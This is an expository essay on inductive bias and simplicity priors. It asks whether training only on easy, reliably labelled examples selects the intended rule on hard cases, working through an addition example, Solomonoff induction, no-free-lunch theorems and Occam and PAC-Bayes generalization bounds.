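# Simplicity priors and which rule easy training data selects

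## What do easy examples leave undecided?

Supervised learning is a common way to build a system that answers questions about new cases. A trainer collects inputs, such as animal photographs or exam questions, and pairs each with a label, the answer the system should give. A training procedure then adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The result is a rule, a function that assigns an answer to every input the model can accept, including the great majority that never appeared in training.

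A rule is consistent with the training data when it gives the training label on every training example. The rule the trainer had in mind may be consistent, but so is a table that stores the training examples and answers "zero" to everything else. Something besides the data must determine which consistent rule a learner ends up with, and this is called inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency" with the training examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without it could only repeat its training labels. But a bias doesn't guarantee correct answers on new inputs, because there is always a consistent rule that gets all of them wrong, and the bias could favour that rule.

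The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs that the source of the training data can produce. A new input can fall inside or outside the support. If the source is a camera that works only by day, a daylight photograph taken tomorrow is inside the support, and a photograph taken at night is outside it. Ordinary testing uses only new daylight photographs, so the trainer can't learn from it how the model handles photographs taken at night.

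### Why the trustworthy labels are the easy ones

Most labels trace back to human judgement, which gets worse as questions get harder. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, points out that labels in medicine and law are expensive and that even experts give noisy answers to hard questions. Hase adds that some hard data can easily cost twice as much as easy data from the same field and contain twice the noise. Even carefully vetted problems can still contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the research-level problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

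Random errors do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors do more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed", such as judging how far an experiment bears on the safety of an AI system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a natural form of the problem, in which labels are good on easy examples and poor on hard ones, and warns that a strong model can learn to imitate such errors.

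A trainer can respond by leaving out the labels for hard examples. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, does this with addition as an experiment, but others do it for practical reasons. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used competition mathematics problems graded into five levels, and gave its models solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes the hope that good supervision on an easy dataset will carry over to a target where supervision is poor. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) trains models on easy data alone and measures success by their performance on hard test data, using a human measure of difficulty, such as school grade, to separate the two.

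An instance can be easy because it is short, because it takes little computation, or because people can judge its answer reliably, and an instance that is easy in one sense may be hard in another. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated how hard questions are for machines from the answers of thousands of language models, and compared the estimates with human measures of difficulty. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on another set but −0.08 on the first. In addition, too, the sums with the longest chains of carries were not the hardest for the models tested in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). Three versions of a model got at least 96.8 per cent of sums right when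 a carry ran through every digit, and at most 73.8 per cent when the digits only suggested a long chain of carries. When the concern is whether to trust a label, the relevant easy instances are those that people can reliably answer correctly.

### Three rules for addition

Suppose the task is addition and the training set contains all one million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A hurried person wrote the labels but made no mistakes on sums this short.

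Rule A is the true sum.

Rule B is ordinary column-by-column addition, except that after three consecutive carries it drops the fourth and restarts the count.

Rule C gives whatever the hurried person would write. It gives the same answer as A when the person adds correctly, but it reproduces the person's mistake when they lose track in a row of nines.

Numbers with three digits have three columns, so they never produce more than three carries in a row, and B never has occasion to drop one. C matches A on these sums by assumption. All three rules therefore give the training label a million times out of a million. On longer numbers they can part:

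| Sum | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 999 + 999 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| 4,210 + 3,105 | 7,315 | 7,315 | what the person writes |
| 19,999 + 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | what the person writes |
| 999,999 + 1 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | what the person writes |

In the last row, the units column adds up to ten, so B writes 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the tens and hundreds columns, for three carries so far. The third carry brings the thousands column to ten, so B writes another 0 but drops the fourth carry. The two remaining nines don't change, and the answer is 990,000.

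A is the rule the trainer intends, and it is correct on both easy and hard instances. B is a shortcut that relies on carries never running past three, which is true throughout training but not outside it. C is a model of human answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the counterparts of A and C in its problem the direct translator and the human simulator.

Some language models appear to add using a rule similar to B. They write a sum from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing the rest. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that two models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, behave as if they looked exactly one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. The models often get the first digit wrong in such cases, but get it right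 when the tens digits alone determine the carry. This lowers accuracy only slightly on random three-digit sums. The paper predicts 97.4 per cent accuracy on the first digit, but that figure treats all nineteen possible digit sums as equally likely. Random digits sum to nine one time in ten, so a better prediction is about 95 per cent. The two models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent. Their training was not limited to easy sums, so these results are little evidence of which rule a model learns when several fit its training data, but they do make a partial carrying rule like B a realistic candidate.

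### Why more of the same data does not help

More data of the same kind would not help in the addition example, because the training set already contains every input of that kind, and any further three-digit example would be a duplicate.

Training data quickly eliminate a rule that makes errors inside the support. For example, a variant of B whose carries stop after the second fails on every training pair that carries three times in a row, such as 999 + 1. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45 per cent of the time, and each later column passes a carry on 55 per cent of the time, so the variant fails on 0.45 × 0.55², or about 13.6 per cent, of the training pairs. The chance that a hundred random training examples include none of these pairs is less than one in a million. B itself fails on 0.45 × 0.55³, or about 7.5 per cent, of all pairs of numbers below 10,000, but all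 of those failures lie outside the support, so even a billion more examples from inside it would not eliminate B.

The same holds for any measure of fit that a trainer computes on easy instances. Let *f* and *g* be two rules, *P* the training distribution, and ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) the loss when *f* answers input *x* and the label is *y*. If *f* and *g* agree on the whole support of *P*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(g(x),y)],$$

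because both sides average the same numbers. Training loss is an average of this sort over the training set. Held-out accuracy is one over examples that the trainer sets aside for testing. A different loss function or a larger test set changes both sides alike. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition: training error comes from data inside the training domain, so it leaves performance elsewhere open.

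Held-out accuracy would still expose the table that answers "zero" to everything it has not stored, but a high score can require surprisingly little. Column addition rests on 200 small facts, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. Each fact gives the digit to write and whether to carry. Shintani observes that the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers contain all 200. When Shintani set aside a random fifth of those sums, a program that only collected such facts from the other four fifths scored 100 per cent on the held-out part. The same program scored zero on a split that excluded sustained carrying from the training part.

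Shintani also trained very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on all 10,000 two-digit sums and then tested them on three-digit ones. At first the models failed even on old sums in a new layout, with 049+007 in place of 49+07. After extra examples had made the layout familiar, the hundreds digit of their answers behaved like a flag for a carry from the tens column. In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit is 1 when the tens column carries and 0 when it does not, so "write the carry" and "add up the hundreds column" agree on the entire training set. The models got under 1 per cent of genuinely three-digit sums right, and further training on duplicates of old examples left them at 1.2 per cent or below. The same number of examples aimed at the hundreds digit raised accuracy only to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, but the models then favoured the true digit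 over the flag. The tie here was not exact, because the models fitted their training data imperfectly. In Shintani's comparison of designs, the best got 92 per cent of two-digit sums right.

A cleaner test is to train several times on identical data. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, using the same examples in the same order but different random initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy on new sums of the trained lengths. Their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and the best model was nearly perfect at 100 digits. Changing only the order of the examples also changed the outcome. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports the same instability in models that learned addition alongside related tasks. Their accuracy quickly stabilized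 within the trained range of up to 16 digits, but varied with the initial weights on sums of 17 to 32 digits.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes a hundred runs training one language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test examples, yet the runs differed greatly on sentence pairs designed to make common heuristics fail. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper finds examples in medical imaging and in predicting clinical risk from health records.

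Networks make different kinds of errors on long sums, and some of these differ from B's. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) traced almost all failures on 20-digit sums to additions with at least three carries, two of them consecutive, which is fairly close to B. Zhou and colleagues found errors about equally common with and without carries, and some of their models failed by adding digits from neighbouring columns. So even the list of plausible rules depends on the network and on how the trainer writes out the sums.

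One hard example with a trustworthy label, such as 19,999 + 1, would rule out B. But if the hurried person supplied the label, it might rule out A instead, because after a single labelling mistake only C still fits all the data. A calculator can check the labels for addition, but trainers turn to easy data for tasks that have no such check. As Bowkis and colleagues note, nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance.

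In probabilistic terms, each training example multiplies the odds of A, B and C by the same factor, so their relative odds are the same after a million examples as before the first. Something other than the examples must therefore favor one rule over the others. It might be the design of the network, its initial weights, or a general preference for rules with a short description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in a fixed language. Christiano and colleagues, comparing their own two candidates, write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", gradient descent being the standard procedure for lowering the loss.

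## Why expect the simplest rule to be the right one?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. One reason to follow it is that a simple rule is easier to understand and check, even if it is no more likely to be correct. Another reason, which rests on a bolder claim, is that simple rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, separates the two as a pragmatic and an epistemic principle. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar distinction for machine learning. He accepted a preference for the simpler of two models that do equally well on new data, but denied that the simpler of two models with equal training error will generally do better on new data. A trainer who hopes that easy examples will select the intended rule needs the claim Domingos denied to be true.

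### Simplicity in bits

People usually measure simplicity in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a rule or a string of labels, is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces it. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so in practice people use the shortest description they have found.

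A simplicity prior gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. A rule with a description of *L* bits gets weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, which is the chance that *L* flips of a fair coin produce that description. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no description is also the beginning of a longer one.

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen developed for statistics, also charges a rule for its errors. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a rule, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover every label. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), the total cost of this two-part code for a rule *p* is

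$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the rule gives to the label *y* on input *x*.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels and a 20-bit rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of them. It gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9. A label that it gets right then costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, and a label that it gets wrong costs −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The 900 right answers cost 137 bits and the 100 wrong ones 332, which makes 469. The table compares this rule with two exact rules and with a table that stores every label:

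| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate rule, 10 per cent wrong | 20 | 469 | 489 |
| Exact rule | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Another exact rule | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A rule's prior weight times the probability it gives to the labels equals 2 to the power of minus its total, so the rule with the smallest total also has the most weight after the data. The prior favors the approximate rule over the 150-bit rule by 130 bits, but the labels favor the 150-bit rule by 469 bits, which leaves the approximate rule 339 bits behind. With only 100 labels, the approximate rule would have had the smallest total, at 67 bits.

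Both exact rules fit every label, so the odds between them depend only on the prior. One rule is 20 bits shorter, so the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in its favour.

Rules A and B for addition are in this position. B is ordinary addition plus an instruction to count carries and drop the fourth, so it takes more bits to write than A in most programming languages. A language with a short built-in command for B would reverse the order. If B takes 20 more bits, the prior favours A by about a million to one. This is the result the trainer wants, but it is only as reliable as the reasons for believing the prior.

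### Long rules must get small weights

One defence is that some preference for short rules is unavoidable. There are infinitely many possible rules, but only finitely many of any given length. If each rule gets a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1, then at most a million rules can have a weight above one in a million. So beyond some length, every rule must have a weight of one in a million or less, and the same argument works for any smaller threshold.

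This is true only in the long run, but a trainer has to choose between particular rules. If we swap the weights of the 150-bit rule and the 170-bit rule, the sum stays the same and the weights still fall off eventually, but the longer rule is now favored by a million to one. We could rearrange the weights of the first trillion rules in the same way.

A subtler version of the argument gives a simple theory and a complex theory equal weight. If the simple theory can be true in only one way, and the complex theory's half is spread evenly over 1,000 possible settings, each setting has a weight of 1 in 2,000. If the data then fit the simple theory and exactly one of those settings equally well, the simple theory is favored by 1,000 to 1. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007), objects that this is still circular, because the equal split between theories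 already gave the simple possibility 1,000 times the weight of any single complex one, and Bayes' theorem only preserves that bias.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed something more ambitious in 1964: a single method of prediction for every pattern that a computer could generate. The predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time. It gives a probability for the next bit, learns what the bit was, and moves on. To find the probabilities, imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. Let *M*(*x*) be the chance that its output begins with the sequence *x*. As the guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives it,

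$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that make the computer *U* print something starting with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of a program. Sequences with short programs get high probabilities, so the method favours continuations that keep the whole sequence compressible.

*M* can also be written as a weighted sum over a list of predictors that includes every computable one. Call the probability that the *i*-th predictor gives to the whole sequence μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), and its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so *M*(*x*) ≥ *w<sub>i</sub>* μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), and taking logarithms gives

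$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 (1/w_i).$$

The left side is the number of bits that Solomonoff's predictor loses on the whole sequence. *M* is said to dominate every computable predictor, meaning that it never does worse than any of them by more than a fixed number of bits. Suppose the sequence follows an exact rule whose weight is 2<sup>−150</sup>. That rule loses nothing, so *M* loses at most 150 bits, however long the sequence gets. *M* loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability below one half, so it makes fewer than 150 such mistakes over the whole sequence.

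Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that simplicity doesn't produce this guarantee. The inequality requires only that each predictor has some positive weight. Even if many long rules get more weight than many short ones, the method still converges on every computable pattern, and only the size of the allowance for each pattern changes. A preference for short rules makes the method converge quickly when the true rule is short and slowly when it is long, which is useful to someone who already expects the true rule to be short.

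Sterkenburg makes a related charge of circularity in an earlier paper. The argument for Occam's razor has two premises, that Solomonoff's predictors prefer compressible sequences and that these predictors are reliable in essentially every case. Here "essentially every case" means every case in which a broadly computable process generates the data. But a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the weighted sums over all such processes. Using one of them therefore means assuming that such a process generates the data, and the second premise is that the predictor will succeed if this assumption holds. Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." The convergence theorem still holds, but by this argument it gives no independent reason to believe the shorter of two rules.

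The link between short programs and high probability also weakens when the process that generates the data is less powerful than a universal computer. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines outputs that are simple but improbable. It concludes that the simpler hypothesis is still often more likely in such settings, but exceptions are not rare.

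Solomonoff's method is also impractical, because no computer can run it. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method could do the same job. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence in which every bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Any approximation that a computer can run therefore loses the guarantee of convergence, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different approximations may not even converge with each other.

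Even the ideal method, Solomonoff's predictor, would not be enough for a trainer with only easy labels. It recovers from a mistake because it is then shown the right answer. Suppose it is given many short sums and then long ones. It is guaranteed to make fewer than 150 mistakes, but they could all fall on the long sums. If nobody supplies the answers to those, the predictor cannot correct itself and the limit no longer applies.

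### Fewest changes of mind

Kelly looked for a defence of simplicity that does not assume simple rules are more probable. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he surveyed the textbook arguments and judged them "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". His own argument concerns how an inquirer reaches the truth and how often she must change her mind before she gets there.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, uses emeralds to illustrate Kelly's argument for Ockham's razor. In the example, either all emeralds are green, or those first examined after some unknown date are blue. One inquirer says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, so she changes her mind at most once. A second inquirer starts with "blue from 2050". If emeralds first examined in 2050 are still green, the second inquirer may switch to "all green", and a blue emerald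 in 2060 would then force her to switch again.

Kelly's theorem covers problems in which evidence arrives as a growing set of "effects", such as signs that a curve needs another term in its equation. It assumes that there are finitely many effects and that each eventually shows up. Kelly counts an inquirer's wrong answers, her changes of mind and how late those changes come. He compares strategies by their worst results among worlds with the same number of effects still to come. The efficient strategies are exactly those that accept only the simplest answer compatible with the evidence and keep it for as long as it stays the simplest. *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, by Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, extends the result to strategies that involve chance.

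Kelly's argument depends on comparing worst cases. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an effect will appear within a year and a 40 per cent chance that it never will. An inquirer who starts with "no effect" can expect 0.6 changes of mind, while one who starts with "effect" and gives up after a year can expect only 0.4. Kelly concedes that the razor has a general advantage on average only if the simpler answer has a prior probability of at least one half, and that assuming this would beg the question.

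Fitzpatrick objects that efficiency of this sort gives no reason for confidence in the simplest theory's predictions. People need such confidence to judge an aircraft fit to fly, and a trainer needs it before relying on a model's answers to hard questions. Easy-only training also removes the later evidence on which Kelly's argument depends. Rule B resembles the blue-emerald theory, since it matches ordinary addition until a sum needs a fourth carry. Starting with A and waiting would be sensible if labels for long sums were coming. But if the labels stop at three digits, no later evidence will force a change of mind, so someone who starts with B will reverse course no more often than someone who starts with A.

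### No free lunch outside the training set

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem gives the most general reason for doubt. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* loosely states that, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible target functions on which the first has lower expected error on inputs outside the training set as there are on which the second does. This holds when each answer is scored as simply right or wrong, even if one algorithm picks the model with the best score on held-out examples and the other picks the model with the worst.

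The proof works by counting, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A learner makes three yes-or-no predictions, so there are eight possible sets of correct answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it makes no errors in one of the eight cases, one error in three cases, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight cases are equally likely, its expected error rate is one half. This is true whether the learner prefers simple rules, prefers complicated rules, or guesses.

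Wolpert's measure of error is the relevant one here because the hard inputs all lie outside the training set by design. It is more open to objection in ordinary applications, where new inputs often resemble or even repeat the training inputs. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all the cases are equally likely, under which the easy labels carry no information about the hard ones. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), describes the general result without that assumption. How well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the actual distribution of target functions. A preference for simplicity therefore helps if real problems tend to have simple answers.

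Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that averaging over all labellings amounts to averaging over noise, because almost every labelling drawn at random is incompressible. They prove that on a large enough set of random labels, a classifier of limited size will almost certainly do no better than guessing, even on the examples it was fitted to. To show that real labels are more compressible, they trained networks on several tables of data and two standard collections of small photographs, then used each network to encode the labels. They counted the bits for the compressed network, the decoding program and the remaining errors. On most of the tables and both photograph collections, the total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

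These measurements show that a uniform average over all labellings does not describe real problems. A preference for simplicity could therefore still help on real problems, even though it is worthless on that average. But the labels in these measurements came with the datasets, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the no-free-lunch question from a model's failure on test inputs that differ in kind from its training inputs.

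### What a short rule is evidence of

There are fewer than 2¹⁵¹ programs of 150 bits or less, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 inputs. If coin flips had produced the labels in the worked example, the chance that any rule of 150 bits or less would fit all of them would be below 2<sup>−849</sup>. Finding such a rule is therefore overwhelming evidence that the labels follow a pattern, even without a prior belief in simplicity. With some further assumptions, learning theory turns this argument into a limit on how often the rule will be wrong on new inputs from the same source.

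However, the 170-bit rule passes the same test. The chance that some rule of that length or less would fit random labels is below 2<sup>−829</sup>. Both rules are much too short to fit by luck, so the fact that they compress the labels doesn't help us choose between them. The same is true of A and B on a million short sums.

The million-to-one odds depend on a separate assumption about which problems people face. Suppose we had many pairs of exact rules that differed in length by 20 bits, and one rule in each pair was the intended one. If the odds were accurate, the longer rule would be the intended one in about one pair in a million. Checking this would require many cases in which two short rules agreed on every easy input and someone later established the answers to the hard ones. Goldblum and colleagues' compressed datasets can't provide such cases, because they show only that the available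 labels have short descriptions.

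## Do Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds cover harder instances?

An Occam bound is an upper limit on how often a short rule that fits its training data will be wrong on new inputs. It holds only for inputs from the same source as the training examples, and the proof shows why.

### Deriving the Occam bound

Suppose a trainer draws *n* examples with yes-or-no labels independently from a distribution *P*. A rule of *L* bits gets weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, as in the simplicity prior, and the weights of all rules add up to at most 1.

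Take a single rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from *P*. It gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent and all come from *P*, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is below

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

Only this step connects the training examples to new inputs. It fails if the examples are copies of one another or if ε is the rule's error rate on some other distribution.

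The trainer now chooses a small probability δ of drawing a misleading sample and divides it among the rules by weight, so that an *L*-bit rule gets a share of δ2<sup>−*L*</sup>. Setting *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup> equal to that share and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If an *L*-bit rule has an error rate above (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n* on new draws from *P*, it fits the whole training set with probability below δ2<sup>−*L*</sup>. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all rules. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent *L*-bit rule, for every *L*, has an error rate no higher than that threshold. The bound holds for all consistent rules at once, so the trainer can look at the data before picking one.

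With *L* = 200, *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 138.6 + 4.6 and the limit is about 1.4 per cent. A lookup table that stores all 10,000 labels needs at least 10,000 bits, so its limit is at least 69 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error rate expected from random guessing.

The weights in this proof only divide up δ among the rules, and they need not reflect anyone's beliefs about which rules are likely. McAllester (2003) stresses in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that such guarantees hold whether or not the prior is true. If a different programming language made the intended rule long and a wrong rule short, the bound would still be valid for both.

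### A twin that fails on every hard instance

Suppose the 200-bit rule is the intended one and is correct on both easy and hard instances. A second rule could be identical except that it gives the opposite answer when the input is hard. If the language has a short test for hardness, such as "more than three digits", this exception might add 20 bits. The second rule agrees with the first on every easy instance and is wrong on every hard one.

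| Rule | Bits | Training errors | Limit on error for new easy instances | Actual error on hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 200 | 0 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Twin | 220 | 0 | 1.6% | 100% |

Both limits are correct. The twin makes no errors on new easy instances, and neither limit covers hard ones. Even if a more elaborate test for hardness took 1,000 bits, the twin would have 1,200 bits and a limit of 8.4 per cent, which many trainers would still accept.

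Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version with photographs. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. One rule that fits this data depends only on the animal. Another also fits, but swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow, so it is wrong on all those photographs. The classical theorems apply equally to both rules, so they cannot explain why a network won't learn the second. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the network will fail, and the paper acknowledges that nobody seriously expects a practical system to learn the swap.

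### One hard example in a thousand

Suppose that hard instances make up 1 in 1,000 of the training distribution and all of the test. A rule's overall training error is at least a thousandth of its error on hard instances, so

$$\text{error on hard instances} \le 1{,}000 \times 1.4\% = 1{,}400\%.$$

An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound tells us nothing. To bring the bound back to 1.4 per cent on the hard instances, the trainer would need 10 million training examples instead of 10,000.

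The few hard examples still help rule out wrong rules. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and the twin fits the sample only if it contains none, which happens about once in 22,000 samples. But a rule that errs on only a tenth of the hard instances fits the sample more than a third of the time, and the bound has to account for all such rules at once.

Aaronson and colleagues generalise this calculation with a weight ratio. This is the lowest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in the test, among all events that have at least some minimum probability in the test. Here it is 1/1,000. The number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows roughly as one over the weight ratio. When the training data contain no hard instances, the weight ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough.

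### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound above covers only rules with no training errors, and it charges for naming one exact rule. A neural network usually makes some errors, and slightly different parameters often give almost the same answers. PAC-Bayes bounds handle both. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": the guarantee holds with high probability and allows a small error rate. In the form that McAllester proved, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every choice of *Q* satisfies

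$$\ell(Q) \;\le\; \hat{\ell}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

Here π is the prior, a weighting of rules that the trainer fixes before seeing the data. *Q* is another weighting, which the trainer may choose afterwards. To predict, the trainer draws a rule at random from *Q* and uses its answer. ℓ̂(*Q*) is the average loss of this procedure on the training examples, and ℓ(*Q*) is its expected loss on new draws from *P*, with losses between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*Q*‖π), is the average of ln(*Q*/π) over rules drawn from *Q*, and it measures how far *Q* is from the prior.

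If *Q* consists of a single *L*-bit rule, the divergence is *L* ln 2, the same penalty as before. For the 200-bit rule with no training errors, the limit is 8.8 per cent. This is looser than 1.4 per cent because the square-root form also covers rules that make training errors. Spreading *Q* over many rules lowers the penalty. If 2¹⁵⁰ different 200-bit rules all fit the data and *Q* gives them equal weight, the divergence falls to 50 ln 2 and the limit to 5.0 per cent.

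The guarantee still covers only one distribution, because *P* produces both the training sample and the new inputs that define ℓ(*Q*). *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) described the guarantees as covering "all IID settings" (independent and identically distributed). The twin construction also works here. It replaces each of the 2¹⁵⁰ rules with a twin that is 20 bits longer and gives the opposite answer on hard instances. The limit rises from 5.0 to 5.7 per cent, and if the original rules were right on the hard instances, the new mixture is wrong on all of them.

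### Bounds for large networks

For a long time such bounds were vacuous for large networks, meaning that they allowed an error rate no better than guessing. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple way to compute one. You can train a network by any method, store it in a file, and use the file's size as the description length. The bound is the training loss plus a penalty that depends on the file size and the number of examples.

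The difficulty is that network files are large. By this formula, a network that fits in a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, needs about 35 million examples to reduce the penalty to 10 percentage points. A network with four billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would need about two trillion. Researchers therefore compress the network drastically before they apply the bound.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They also found that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. But the compressed models wrote poor text, and the bounds treated each document as one independent example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on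 Larger Language Models*, counted tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts, instead of documents. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the models needed less compression. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes high-quality text.

A bound can count as non-vacuous even if it is only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits of loss per token for GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss was 7.37 bits.

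Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to the measured performance. They studied fine-tuning in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the ones that pass. They trained an ordinary update to a model with four billion parameters, trained a tiny update to imitate its effect, and rounded the tiny update's numbers to five levels. Only this rounded update counts towards the description length, because the original model was fixed beforehand. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy.

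The mathematics questions ranged from high-school problems to the International Mathematical Olympiad, so this guarantee does cover some hard problems, but only as part of the training mixture and only because the trainers had answers to check against. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds apply only when the model's use matches its training distribution, and that under a shift they would need labelled examples from the new distribution. Those labels are missing for the hard instances in question. If a thousand were available, and nobody had used them to choose the model, an ordinary test would limit the error rate to 4.8 percentage points above the measured one with 99 per cent confidence. Description length would not enter this bound, so it would be the same whether the rule took 200 bits to describe or 200 billion.

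Even on easy instances, a test on fresh examples usually puts a lower limit on the error rate than a compression bound does, so the bounds are more interesting for what they explain. If a rule makes no errors on 1,000 fresh examples, its error rate is below 0.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, compared with 1.4 per cent from the Occam bound on 10,000 training examples. For real networks too, the best current bounds are much weaker than estimates from held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

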